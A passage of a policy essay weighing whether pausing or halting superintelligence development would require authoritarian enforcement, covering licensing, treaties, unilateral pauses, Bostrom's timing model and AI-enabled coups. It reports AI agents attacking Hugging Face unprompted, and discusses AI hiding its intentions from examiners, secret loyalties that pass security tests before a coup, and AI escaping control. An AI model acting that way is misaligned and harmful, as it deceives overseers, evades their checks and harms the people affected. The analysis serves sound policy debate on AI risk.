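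The statement's history so far gives this some support. Representative Don Beyer signed it and a year later was one of the members behind the SAFE AI Act, which names an enforcer.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that the loudest opponents of the statement did not expect superintelligence for years, so they should have expected a ban to do almost no harm in the meantime. That argument is weaker now than it was in October 2025, because the heads of the leading companies think they may soon automate AI research, and a ban that took effect today could stop work already under way.

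Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which campaigners rightly demanded an end to before anyone had written a legal definition of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out than a ban on superintelligence, and Mowshowitz wasn't sure that this mattered. It matters a good deal, because Britain could make its own children safer by taking them out of the mills, whatever France did. A country that bans superintelligence at home is still exposed to one built elsewhere.

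Ball partly accepted another comparison, to the abolition of slavery, which is closer. Abolitionists also began with a moral demand that named no enforcer. The British government later used the Royal Navy to enforce it, stopping foreign slave ships at sea. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours without Brazil's consent to seize slave ships, and Brazil passed an effective ban within months. Hardly anyone now thinks the prospect of such enforcement should have kept the abolitionists silent, though a critic who warned in 1800 that their demand would end in naval coercion would have been right.

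### Tegmark's safety standards and a developer abroad

In the debate, Tegmark offered an answer that seems to avoid both the definition and the cartel. He said a law need not mention superintelligence. Governments could treat AI as they treat restaurants, aircraft and medicines, and require a company to show independent experts that its product is safe enough before selling it. The developer of a modest system might have to show that the system won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons, while the developer of a very powerful one would have to show that people can keep it under control. A company that couldn't convince the experts would have to wait until it could.

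Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, and Tegmark agreed. So the enforcer would be an ordinary national regulator, with the faults and safeguards of any licensing agency. Ball also objected that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation officials check whether the alloy in a turbine blade meets a published standard and whether the firm that made the blade manages its risks properly, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that its plane will never crash.

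Tegmark thought the two approaches were compatible, because the government can set a target and let companies work out how to meet it. Aviation works this way. Under American rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flying hours. Engineers can defend such a figure because they have tested the parts and understand how those parts fail. No one has comparable figures for the parts of an AI system, so for some time a regulator who insisted on them would in effect be imposing a ban. Tegmark would probably accept that, but it makes his proposal less like ordinary safety regulation than it sounds.

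His main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He told the audience that it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. It actually harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence.

The true story supports safety standards better than Tegmark's version does, but it also shows where the comparison fails. Kelsey had no power over the West German company that made thalidomide, and she didn't need any, because a mother in Ohio was safe as long as nobody gave her the drug, however much of it the company sold in Hamburg. But if a superintelligence escaped human control in Hamburg, an American regulator's refusal to approve it would not protect Ohio.

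Suppose the United States adopts Tegmark's standards and a foreign company starts to train a superintelligence without meeting them. If the company wants American customers, the regulator has influence over it, just as foreign drug makers submit to American trials so that they can sell there. A company that needs American chips is also open to pressure. But a government laboratory that already has the chips and wants the system for its own use can ignore the standards. The United States would then have to persuade that government, threaten it or accept the risk. A safety standard therefore leaves the United States with the same choices that advocates of a treaty face.

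Other countries might adopt the same standards for their own reasons. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the statement, says the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed it too. If every government with a capable developer came to fear superintelligence, each could police its own companies, and no one would need to police the governments. But Labenz concedes that a ban in only one country carries competitive risks "that aren't easily hand-waved away".

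### The slowdowns that AI companies proposed in 2026

The 2026 proposals from inside the industry were more modest. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which proposes no limits. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, so that the option would exist if the world needed it. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A comment published with the statement warns that the plan works "only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse.

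In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for going further. AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought the pause campaigners had wanted in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

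His plan has three steps, which need progressively more co-operation:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already work alongside resident supervisors in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without a government's help.
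3. Democratic governments try to co-ordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own. That commitment is voluntary, though Amodei wants governments to require it of the other companies. The second step could also be voluntary, but a firm that broke the agreement would gain an advantage over those that kept it, so the agreement would need some penalty to last. The third step has no enforcer.

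*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three grounds: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build AI safely. But he has moved much closer to naming a domestic enforcer. In passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he wants the government to be able to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend "substantially", before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones.

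An agency could use that last power to turn pacing into a pause, even if it didn't call it one. Raising the waiting period to three years would stop most AI-driven progress for that time.

Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, welcomes the waiting period but finds it too short. In his group's model, a wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued. These estimates are medians, and the uncertainty around them is very wide. Even five months is less than half of the shorter delay that Amodei hoped for in September, so his other measures would have to provide the rest of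 the delay.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei would rely more on keeping China behind. He supports three bills on chips and export controls, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These bills do involve compulsion, because a country that can't buy chips hasn't agreed to go without them. Such pressure on a foreign state is part of what can allow a plan to demand less of American companies.

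Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt shared limits on their models' capabilities. Such limits address the danger more directly than limits on computing power, and they do not go out of date when training gets cheaper. But they are harder to check. An inspector can count chips before a training run begins, but can test a model's abilities only after they have developed, and a developer may not know what a model can do until somebody finds the right way to prompt it. Companies would need to agree on the tests and trust one another's results. Without a regulator, each company would keep to a shared limit only as long as it believed the others were doing the same.

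### One company pausing alone

A company that stops by its own decision coerces no one, so the charge of authoritarianism doesn't apply. David Sacks told the companies in September to stop if they were worried. The usual objection is that a voluntary stop would achieve nothing or do harm. Anthropic warned in June that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

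Alexander (2026) developed this objection at length in *Against SURA* on 31 October. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies worried about AI must stop whether or not anyone else does, and that their employees should quit. He extends this view to countries, which would have to restrict AI at home even if their rivals raced on.

Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that would ideally last for decades. Plan C applies if there is no such pause. The companies that care most about alignment, making AI systems do what people intend, would stay ahead of the rest. Just before superintelligence, they would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted, perhaps two months or six, and use very advanced models to help with alignment research. They would release the result at the last moment before a less careful company overtook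 them. A company that stops early gives up the lead that Plan C depends on.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that almost nobody sensible wants the version Alexander attacked. He describes a better one, in which a leading company announces that it has stopped research on making its models more capable and defines for itself what that means. It moves the staff to alignment and to its products, and invites other companies and countries to help improve the definition. If the others don't follow, it starts training again.

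The disagreement is partly about how to use a lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead and uses two of them on an early pause, during which its staff work on safety. Its rivals might then join in, and everyone would stop for another two years. If all months are equally useful for safety work, the company loses nothing by pausing early, because it gets its six months either way, and any chance of a wider pause makes the early one worthwhile. Alexander argues that the last months are worth more, because researchers can then study models on the brink of superintelligence. If each of those months is worth three early ones, the company gives up the equivalent of six early months and gets two, a net loss of four. A wider pause would add 24, so the chance of one has to be above one in six, or about 17 percent, for the early pause to be worthwhile. Nobody knows the real figure, so two people who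 both want a global pause could disagree about whether to pause early.

Irving also disputes Alexander's claim that it is plainly easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to stop. A company that has promised to pause if others do must act on ambiguous evidence about what the others are doing, which Irving thinks companies rarely do. He is probably right, but this weakens his own proposal too. A company following it has to decide whether its rivals have really paused, and it loses money while it decides. If a rival cancels a large training run but continues with small experiments, the company could see that as a success or a failure, depending on how much it wants to resume.

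Others attacked Plan C on moral grounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause may well fail and that the world should prepare for that. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that reasonable forms of stopping probably help even Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* with the views of people who openly want America to dominate. He finds Plan C's tone much wiser but its content the same, since the argument in both is that "we are the good guys" and should therefore build the dangerous technology first.

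In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said he prefers a mutual pause and would next choose a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender, just as he would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms on the grounds that war is evil. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, offered a different comparison, in which a drug cartel is arming to overthrow the Mexican government and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In that case, the government would surely arrest both groups.

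Pace's example adds a government that can arrest people. Where such an authority exists, it can stop every developer, so nobody has to choose the least bad one. Ukraine fights because no such authority will protect it. The two analogies therefore differ on the point that critics of a pause raise, which is whether anyone can make all the developers stop. Plan C needs no state coercion, but it still involves domination, because it ends with one or two companies releasing a superintelligence into a world that never agreed to it.

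### Companies that govern themselves

Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, fears that the companies would govern themselves, whereas Ball and Thiel fear that a slowdown would give governments too much power. If a few firms decide among themselves how fast AI may advance and what counts as safe, they are deciding for everyone, and voters can't remove them.

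This is a fair criticism of the voluntary proposals. A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Firms that agree on a speed limit might set it where it suits them, or use it to hold back a new competitor. Amodei's November essay partly addresses this by proposing mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and by keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both measures bring back the state's power to compel. A critic who objects to the voluntary version because nobody controls the companies can't consistently object to the legal version because the state does, although the two complaints come from different critics.

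### How much each proposal compels and what it could secure

The proposals run roughly from the least compulsion to the most:

| Proposal | Who could be compelled | What it could secure |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone (Irving) | Nobody | That company's restraint, and a chance that others follow |
| Careful companies pause together (Alexander's Plan C) | Nobody | A delay as long as their joint lead |
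| Voluntary outside evaluators (Amodei, September) | Nobody | Knowledge of what one company is doing, but no delay |
| Shared capability limits (Pachocki) | Nobody, unless a government adopts them | A common stopping point for companies that keep their word |
| Waiting period and power to block models (Amodei, November) | Companies in one country | A delay of some months, or more if officials extend it |
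| Safety standards (Tegmark) | Companies in one country, and foreign ones that want its customers | No unapproved superintelligence in that country |
| National pause during negotiations (Lifland) | Companies in one country | A delay limited by the national lead, unless a deal follows |
| Draft treaty of November 2025 | Companies, researchers and, in the end, states that refuse to join | A worldwide halt while inspectors can still find the chips |

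The proposals differ in how much safety they would gain from a given amount of compulsion. Tegmark's standards and Lifland's pause would be strict with American companies, but neither could stop a determined foreign government. A voluntary pause might achieve far more than the table suggests if it persuaded China to negotiate. But none of the first seven proposals can guarantee that nobody will build a superintelligence, and anyone who thinks a single one would be fatal needs that guarantee.

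The Statement on Superintelligence has no row in the table because its signatories never chose an enforcer. If they want each country to regulate its own developers, as Russell's comment and Tegmark's standards suggest, the charge of world government doesn't apply to them, but national regulation would not secure what many of them say they want. If they mean that nobody on Earth may build superintelligence, they need something like the arrangement in the last row, and Ball is right that fewer people would have signed a statement calling for that.

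## Whether a temporary halt would become permanent control

Advocates of a pause say it will end on a set date or once researchers know how to control the next generation of models. Critics fear that it might go on forever, so that nobody ever gets the benefits of advanced AI. They also fear that it might end but leave behind the registers, inspectors and legal powers that governments created to enforce it. Either could happen without the other. Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning with no end date, and none needed a police state to do so. A permanent halt is therefore authoritarian only if governments need harsh powers to maintain it.

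### How a pause could become indefinite

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett made the fullest case that a pause would last. He thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that laws with no fixed expiry date would delay, by more than ten years, AI that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

He saw three ways this could happen. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law because they feared AI as they fear human cloning. They could keep extending a pause they had meant to be short. Or they could regulate so strictly that nobody could comply in practice. He gives American nuclear power as an example of the last. Companies may legally build new plants, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

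His example of an extended pause is Germany. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every plant. The last three shut in April 2023. This is good evidence that a short pause can become a long one, but Germany had a special reason to extend its pause, because its parliament had first voted to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima. Japan, where the accident happened, also shut down all its reactors, but began restarting them in 2015.

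Barnett's other examples are also mixed. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, and after three years the American government ended its 2014 pause on funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Barnett contrasts these with the bans on cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. But the nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, which both countries continued for decades.

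Bans on human cloning have probably lasted partly because few people badly want to clone anyone. Many companies and governments want advanced AI, so a pause would have powerful opponents from the start.

### Why a pause could be hard to end

Barnett expected governments to extend a pause by default because he saw no way to "prove" that a new system was safe. An AI might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. He doubted that any company could meet that standard within decades, or perhaps centuries, unless researchers got much better at reading a model's internal workings.

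This is a serious problem for the Statement on Superintelligence, which makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the halt, but less so for a pause with a lower standard. Regulators approve medicines without proof that they are harmless, because going without a medicine also does harm. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes a similar point about AI in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He supports serious efforts to restrain AI, but warns that very high standards for lifting a halt can be a mistake, since other dangers to civilisation continue during the delay. He would rather have regulators approve development one stage at a time.

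Approval in stages would be much harder under a treaty than in one country. To judge whether an American model was safe, an international body might need to know how the company had built it. The United States would assume that any Chinese officials on that body would send the details home for use in a secret project. Carlsmith thinks this could be a significant barrier to cooperation. Rival governments might therefore find it easier to agree to halt development than to agree on how to resume it.

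A long halt could also make restarting more dangerous. If chips and training methods kept improving, developers could make a sudden leap once governments lifted the rules. Barnett thought people who foresaw this leap might extend the pause, which would make the eventual leap larger.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that governments might procrastinate, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but finds the water too cold each time the moment comes. Repeated delay could happen even if everyone reasoned consistently, because people who are neither very old nor very sick may prefer to wait a few more decades for safer AI, and another group of healthy people may feel the same after that. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing.

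In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart AI for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to someone on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if advanced AI is as good as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it. She also finds it odd to sacrifice so much to keep the decision in the hands of today's society, as if later generations would be less able to make it. She adds that she may be missing something.

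Bostrom's swimmer delays despite remembering the water, so remembering AI's benefits may not be enough to end a halt. But a government that puts off AI can lose ground to a rival, which gives it a reason to act that the swimmer lacks. Grace is therefore probably right about a halt that competing states can leave, but less clearly right about one that a single authority controls.

A newer argument holds that a halt could become permanent without any authority enforcing it. The LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on enormous investment, which would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. A pause would then probably bring an "AI winter", with only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

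If so, governments would have little to enforce after the first few years, because few companies would try to break the rules. Barnett believes nearly the opposite, that the rewards of AI are so large that only extreme measures could hold everyone back, and the fear of permanent control depends on that view being right.

### What it would take to hold a halt for decades

Barnett compares AI with tax havens. Governments would collect more money if every country taxed capital properly, but each can gain by undercutting the rest, so havens survive. He argues that the temptation would be much greater with AI, because a country that broke an agreement to halt development might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined. He thinks a long halt would probably require a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

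He also expected the cost of breaking the rules to fall sharply. Using one estimate of how much computing the human brain does, he suggested that training a human-level AI might eventually take only 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, at that rate the price would return to its earlier level in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and he thought stopping them would mean policing what people ordinarily consider free speech.

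Barnett concluded that "a global police state" was plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he called this uncertain. He also feared that the habits of such a state would outlast it, much as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans long after reunification.

All of this concerns a halt that lasts for decades. Barnett told his critics more than once that he was quite uncertain about a brief pause, and he supported some regulation, including compulsory liability insurance and licences to deploy powerful systems. He also agreed that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that such a catastrophe was coming, because it relied on abstract arguments and not on how real systems behaved. He made that judgment before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging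 Face, so critics who quote his conclusion today may be relying on a view of the evidence that he no longer holds.

One reply to the essay accepted that an indefinite pause might require totalitarian rule, but denied that this made such rule much more likely. It argued that people and states "will almost certainly prefer not-pausing to totalitarianism" and so would let the pause fail. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian governments had great influence in the last century. These facts show that totalitarian rule is possible, but the reply was about how much a pause would add to the risk, and it is hard to think of a government that became totalitarian to keep a commitment about technology.

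The reply has its own weakness, because governments are unlikely to face such a clear choice. They would instead make smaller decisions, such as whether to extend a register from large clusters to smaller ones, or whether to let the police see it. Through a series of these decisions, a country could move far toward a police state without anyone voting for one.

Another replier called for strict rules for dangerous AI "forever", with particular systems approved once experts could show they were safe. Barnett did not object to permanent rules of that kind and said he was arguing against a ban on building the technology at all. Food safety laws have no end date either, and people don't see them as a permanent emergency.

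### Powers that outlast an emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government takes new powers in a war or depression and gives up many of them afterwards. In his account, it still remains larger than it would have been without the crisis, and the next crisis adds to what is left. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917, during the First World War, and President Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close every bank in the country. Higgs thought public opinion mattered as much as the laws, because people get used to a power once they have lived with it.

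Some emergency powers disappear quickly. The American government stopped rationing petrol within a day of Japan's surrender in 1945, since it had no other use for the coupons. But Britain kept its wartime identity cards, introduced in 1939, until 1952 because the police and many government departments found them useful. It scrapped them only after a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card and a senior judge criticised the police for demanding it.

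If an AI halt followed this pattern, governments would probably lift the ban on training before they gave up the monitoring. The ban would cost some of the world's richest companies a lot of money, and they would lobby against it. Files on researchers and stored copies of customers' messages would cost little to keep, and police and intelligence agencies could easily find other uses for them.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments have usually ended either when foreign armies defeated them, as with Nazi Germany, or when they softened under new leaders, as with the Soviet Union after Stalin died. He gives this as a reason to fear a worldwide regime in particular. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also describes these two endings.

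Caplan explains on Econlib (2005) that foreign rivals also affect who leads a totalitarian state next. A state that competes with freer countries must let its future leaders learn from them to avoid falling dangerously behind, but what those leaders learn can weaken their faith in the system. A world state would have no rivals to defeat it or to weaken its future leaders' faith. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5 percent, though he admits that this involves guesswork. He also warns that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring this one about.

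*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers lasting totalitarian rule less likely than some other disasters because it requires several unlikely steps, including a regime dominating much of the world and then securing its position. Caplan's argument, like Thiel's, applies far less to a treaty, because a treaty would leave the United States and China as rivals. But under a strict worldwide halt, no rival country would keep developing AI and show the others what they were missing. Bostrom gives this as a reason an international ban could lead the world to give up advanced AI permanently.

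Carlsmith suggests expiry dates, public reporting and oversight by several independent bodies. Expiry dates have a mixed record. Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. It then made fourteen of them permanent and kept renewing the other two until 2020, when it let them lapse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of twenty-five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

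Inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2001, after thirteen years, as the treaty required. American inspectors had lived beside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors had lived beside one in Utah. Foreign inspectors may be the easiest part of a halt to remove, because few governments like having them. A domestic agency has employees and political allies who want to keep it, so its expiry date matters more.

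The right to withdraw from a treaty protects powerful countries better than weaker ones. If the United States or China left a halt, the other members could do little about it. A weaker country that left could face the airstrikes that Yudkowsky and Soares would threaten. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

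### How long a halt would be worth

Governments need fewer powers to enforce a three-year halt than a thirty-year one, so it matters how long a halt should last. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have an average of about 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence could cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. On those assumptions, launching it immediately would lengthen the average person's expected life unless it had more than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

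Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the risk quickly enough. In the simplest version of his model, the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. The best delay is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and more than nine years if it starts at 50 percent. In Bostrom's more detailed versions, the best course is often to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for some months or a few years while researchers test the actual system.

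The model counts only people who are alive now. In 2003, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to humanity's future by one percentage point. The two results differ so much mainly because they count different people. Many people's views lie between the two, since they care whether humanity survives them but would not give up their own lives for a tiny improvement in its chances.

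Neither calculation includes the risk of authoritarian rule. Bostrom's 2026 model treats the launch date as a free choice, and he discusses politics separately, in a long list of ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might create "a strong control apparatus" and the future become more totalitarian, or a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so he identifies the danger but doesn't show that it outweighs the benefits of a pause.

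He is also much less worried about a pause by one leading company, since it ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium could last too long, and an international ban even longer. But he thinks the United States and China might avoid some of these risks by suspending large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers were idle.

Carlsmith gives future generations much more weight, but his reasoning still supports a fairly short halt. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year. So he thinks another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. He expects a halt to meet that threshold easily for some years, but perhaps not for decades. He also thinks that a large coalition could control chips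 to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research.

### A ten-year halt

Suppose most countries agree to a ten-year halt on a kind of model that now takes 100,000 chips to train. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Suppose the halt does not slow this, the model would have had a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at the start, and safety research removes a quarter of the remaining risk each year.

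| Years into the halt | Chips needed | Remaining risk | Where inspectors would have to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 30% | The largest data centers |
| 2 | 12,500 | 17% | Large data centers |
| 4 | 1,600 | 9.5% | Buildings that resemble ordinary businesses |
| 6 | 200 | 5.3% | A couple of shipping containers |
| 8 | 24 | 3.0% | Office server rooms |
| 10 | 3 | 1.7% | Any office or home |

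The first four years would provide more than 70 percent of the benefit, and inspectors would spend most of that time at large industrial sites. The last six years would bring most of the monitoring that Barnett feared, but would reduce the risk by only about 8 more percentage points. In the eighth year, the halt would reduce the risk by one percentage point, the top of Carlsmith's range. Someone who cared only about people alive today might end the halt around then, while someone who gave more weight to future generations would continue it.

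These figures depend heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If it removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, the risk would still be 24 percent after four years and 18 percent after ten. More than half of the benefit would then come in the last six years, so the argument for ending the halt early would be much weaker. If the halt made training methods improve half as fast, a forbidden run would still need about 550 chips after ten years, and inspectors would have no reason to search homes.

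Ending the halt would also get harder with time. After four years, a company with 100,000 chips would have 64 times as many as it would by then need for the forbidden model, and after ten years about 33,000 times as many. Governments would have good reason to raise the limit in steps, starting well before the tenth year.

Governments could also decide at the start how far monitoring may go. A treaty might bar inspectors from ever monitoring anyone with fewer than 1,000 chips. As training got cheaper, governments would have to let the halt lapse for smaller and smaller users instead of extending the search to them. In this example, they would reach that limit after about four and a half years, with the risk of catastrophe still at roughly 8 percent. Many people would find that intolerable and ask for more time, which governments could give them only by searching smaller places.

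## Whether uncontrolled AI is the greater authoritarian danger

Showing that a long halt would need dangerous powers addresses only one side of the choice. The alternative is that companies and governments keep building more capable AI, which many advocates of a halt think is more likely to lead to tyranny. If they are right, the fear of authoritarian rule is a reason to support a halt. Their argument is mostly about AI that does exactly what its owner wants, so even people who doubt that AI will escape human control have to answer it.

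### How obedient AI could help a tyrant

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but the elite units they needed would not take part, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government jailed him and other officers led the troops instead. Still, a ruler who has to worry about refusals must keep many armed people reasonably content.

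Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit, even in established democracies. A president or general who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person would not have to persuade anyone. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots using them would pass security tests and later join a coup. A few people with sole access to the best AI could also use it for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, gradually gaining power until they could seize the rest.

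No one has yet staged such a coup, and armies still need people to fuel, repair and load their machines. Most of the remedies Davidson and colleagues recommend would not require a halt. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let auditors look for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several institutions. Governments could buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. An AI that reliably refused unlawful orders might even be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But it would protect people only as long as nobody could secretly retrain it, and governments might need extra time to prevent that.

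AI also makes surveillance cheap. In 1989 the East German secret police had roughly 90,000 full-time staff, and about twice as many informers, to watch 16 million people. A person speaks about 16,000 words a day, or nearly 6 million a year. In 2025 a small language model could process a million words for about 15 cents, so processing a year of that person's speech would cost less than a dollar, once someone had recorded and transcribed it.

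In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that a government could use powerful AI to list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so. He notes that American officials could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently, nobody could have sorted through that many recordings.

The last danger is that one country or company gets far ahead in AI. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could defend against hostile drones, hacking and propaganda. Since each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leader's advantage might keep growing. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter the leader, because it might find a rival's submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches.

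He doubts that a balance between several powers would protect their citizens either. Each government could still repress its people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. This weakens Caplan's hope that competition with freer countries will soften a totalitarian state, because a ruler whose police and soldiers are machines relies less on people believing in the system.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed in order by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. He would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's Claude runs on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. The Decoder sees no basic conflict with Amodei's rules,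 but warns that Anthropic's products could still strengthen autocracy at home.

These fears did not lead Amodei to support a halt. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. A reader of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a critical review of his essay, asked whether he might yet find evidence that would persuade China. The question is fair, since a ruling party that has worked hard to keep control has an obvious reason to fear losing it to a machine. In a later essay Amodei called for collective action, and by September he was proposing a slowdown.

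### Whether a treaty would carry less risk

Scher and colleagues share Amodei's fear of AI-enabled tyranny but want everyone to stop pursuing superintelligence. They claim that "the default trajectory carries far greater authoritarianism risk" than their treaty would. They argue that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give them unrivalled economic, military or technological power. A private company would probably build it, perhaps with government help but little public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. Little would then stop those people from making their rule permanent. The treaty would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until governments had created institutions to control it.

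This is a good reason to worry about the present course, but it doesn't establish that the risk is "far greater". Scher and colleagues give no probability for either kind of tyranny and no source for the figure of one to ten people. Elsewhere in the paper they say only that they think the treaty carries less risk, which is about as much as their argument supports.

The claim also fits awkwardly with Scher and colleagues' main reason for wanting a treaty. They don't think developers are on track to control a superintelligence, and nobody can use an uncontrolled one to rule the world. Suppose a race had a 90 percent chance of producing a superintelligence that escaped control, and that in the other 10 percent of cases whoever controlled it became a dictator half the time. The race would then end in human dictatorship only 5 percent of the time, and a treaty that lasted for decades might well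 carry a higher risk of dictatorship than that. On those figures, Scher and colleagues would still have an overwhelming case for a treaty, but it would rest on preventing extinction. The claim about tyranny better suits someone who expects developers to succeed in making AI obedient.

A halt would also do more against some of these dangers than others. Replacing an army or outwitting every rival would take much better AI than governments have now, so a halt could prevent or at least delay that. Surveillance needs the least further progress. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so a police force could use them to get better at reading citizens' messages throughout the halt. Preventing this would require a separate rule about how governments use AI. Amodei proposes an international taboo and would treat some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against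 humanity.

A halt also doesn't settle who will control superintelligence after the halt ends. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. If governments allowed only that project, its managers could gain the same power that the treaty had kept from a private company. They might be more accountable than the company, but only if governments had used the halt to make them so.

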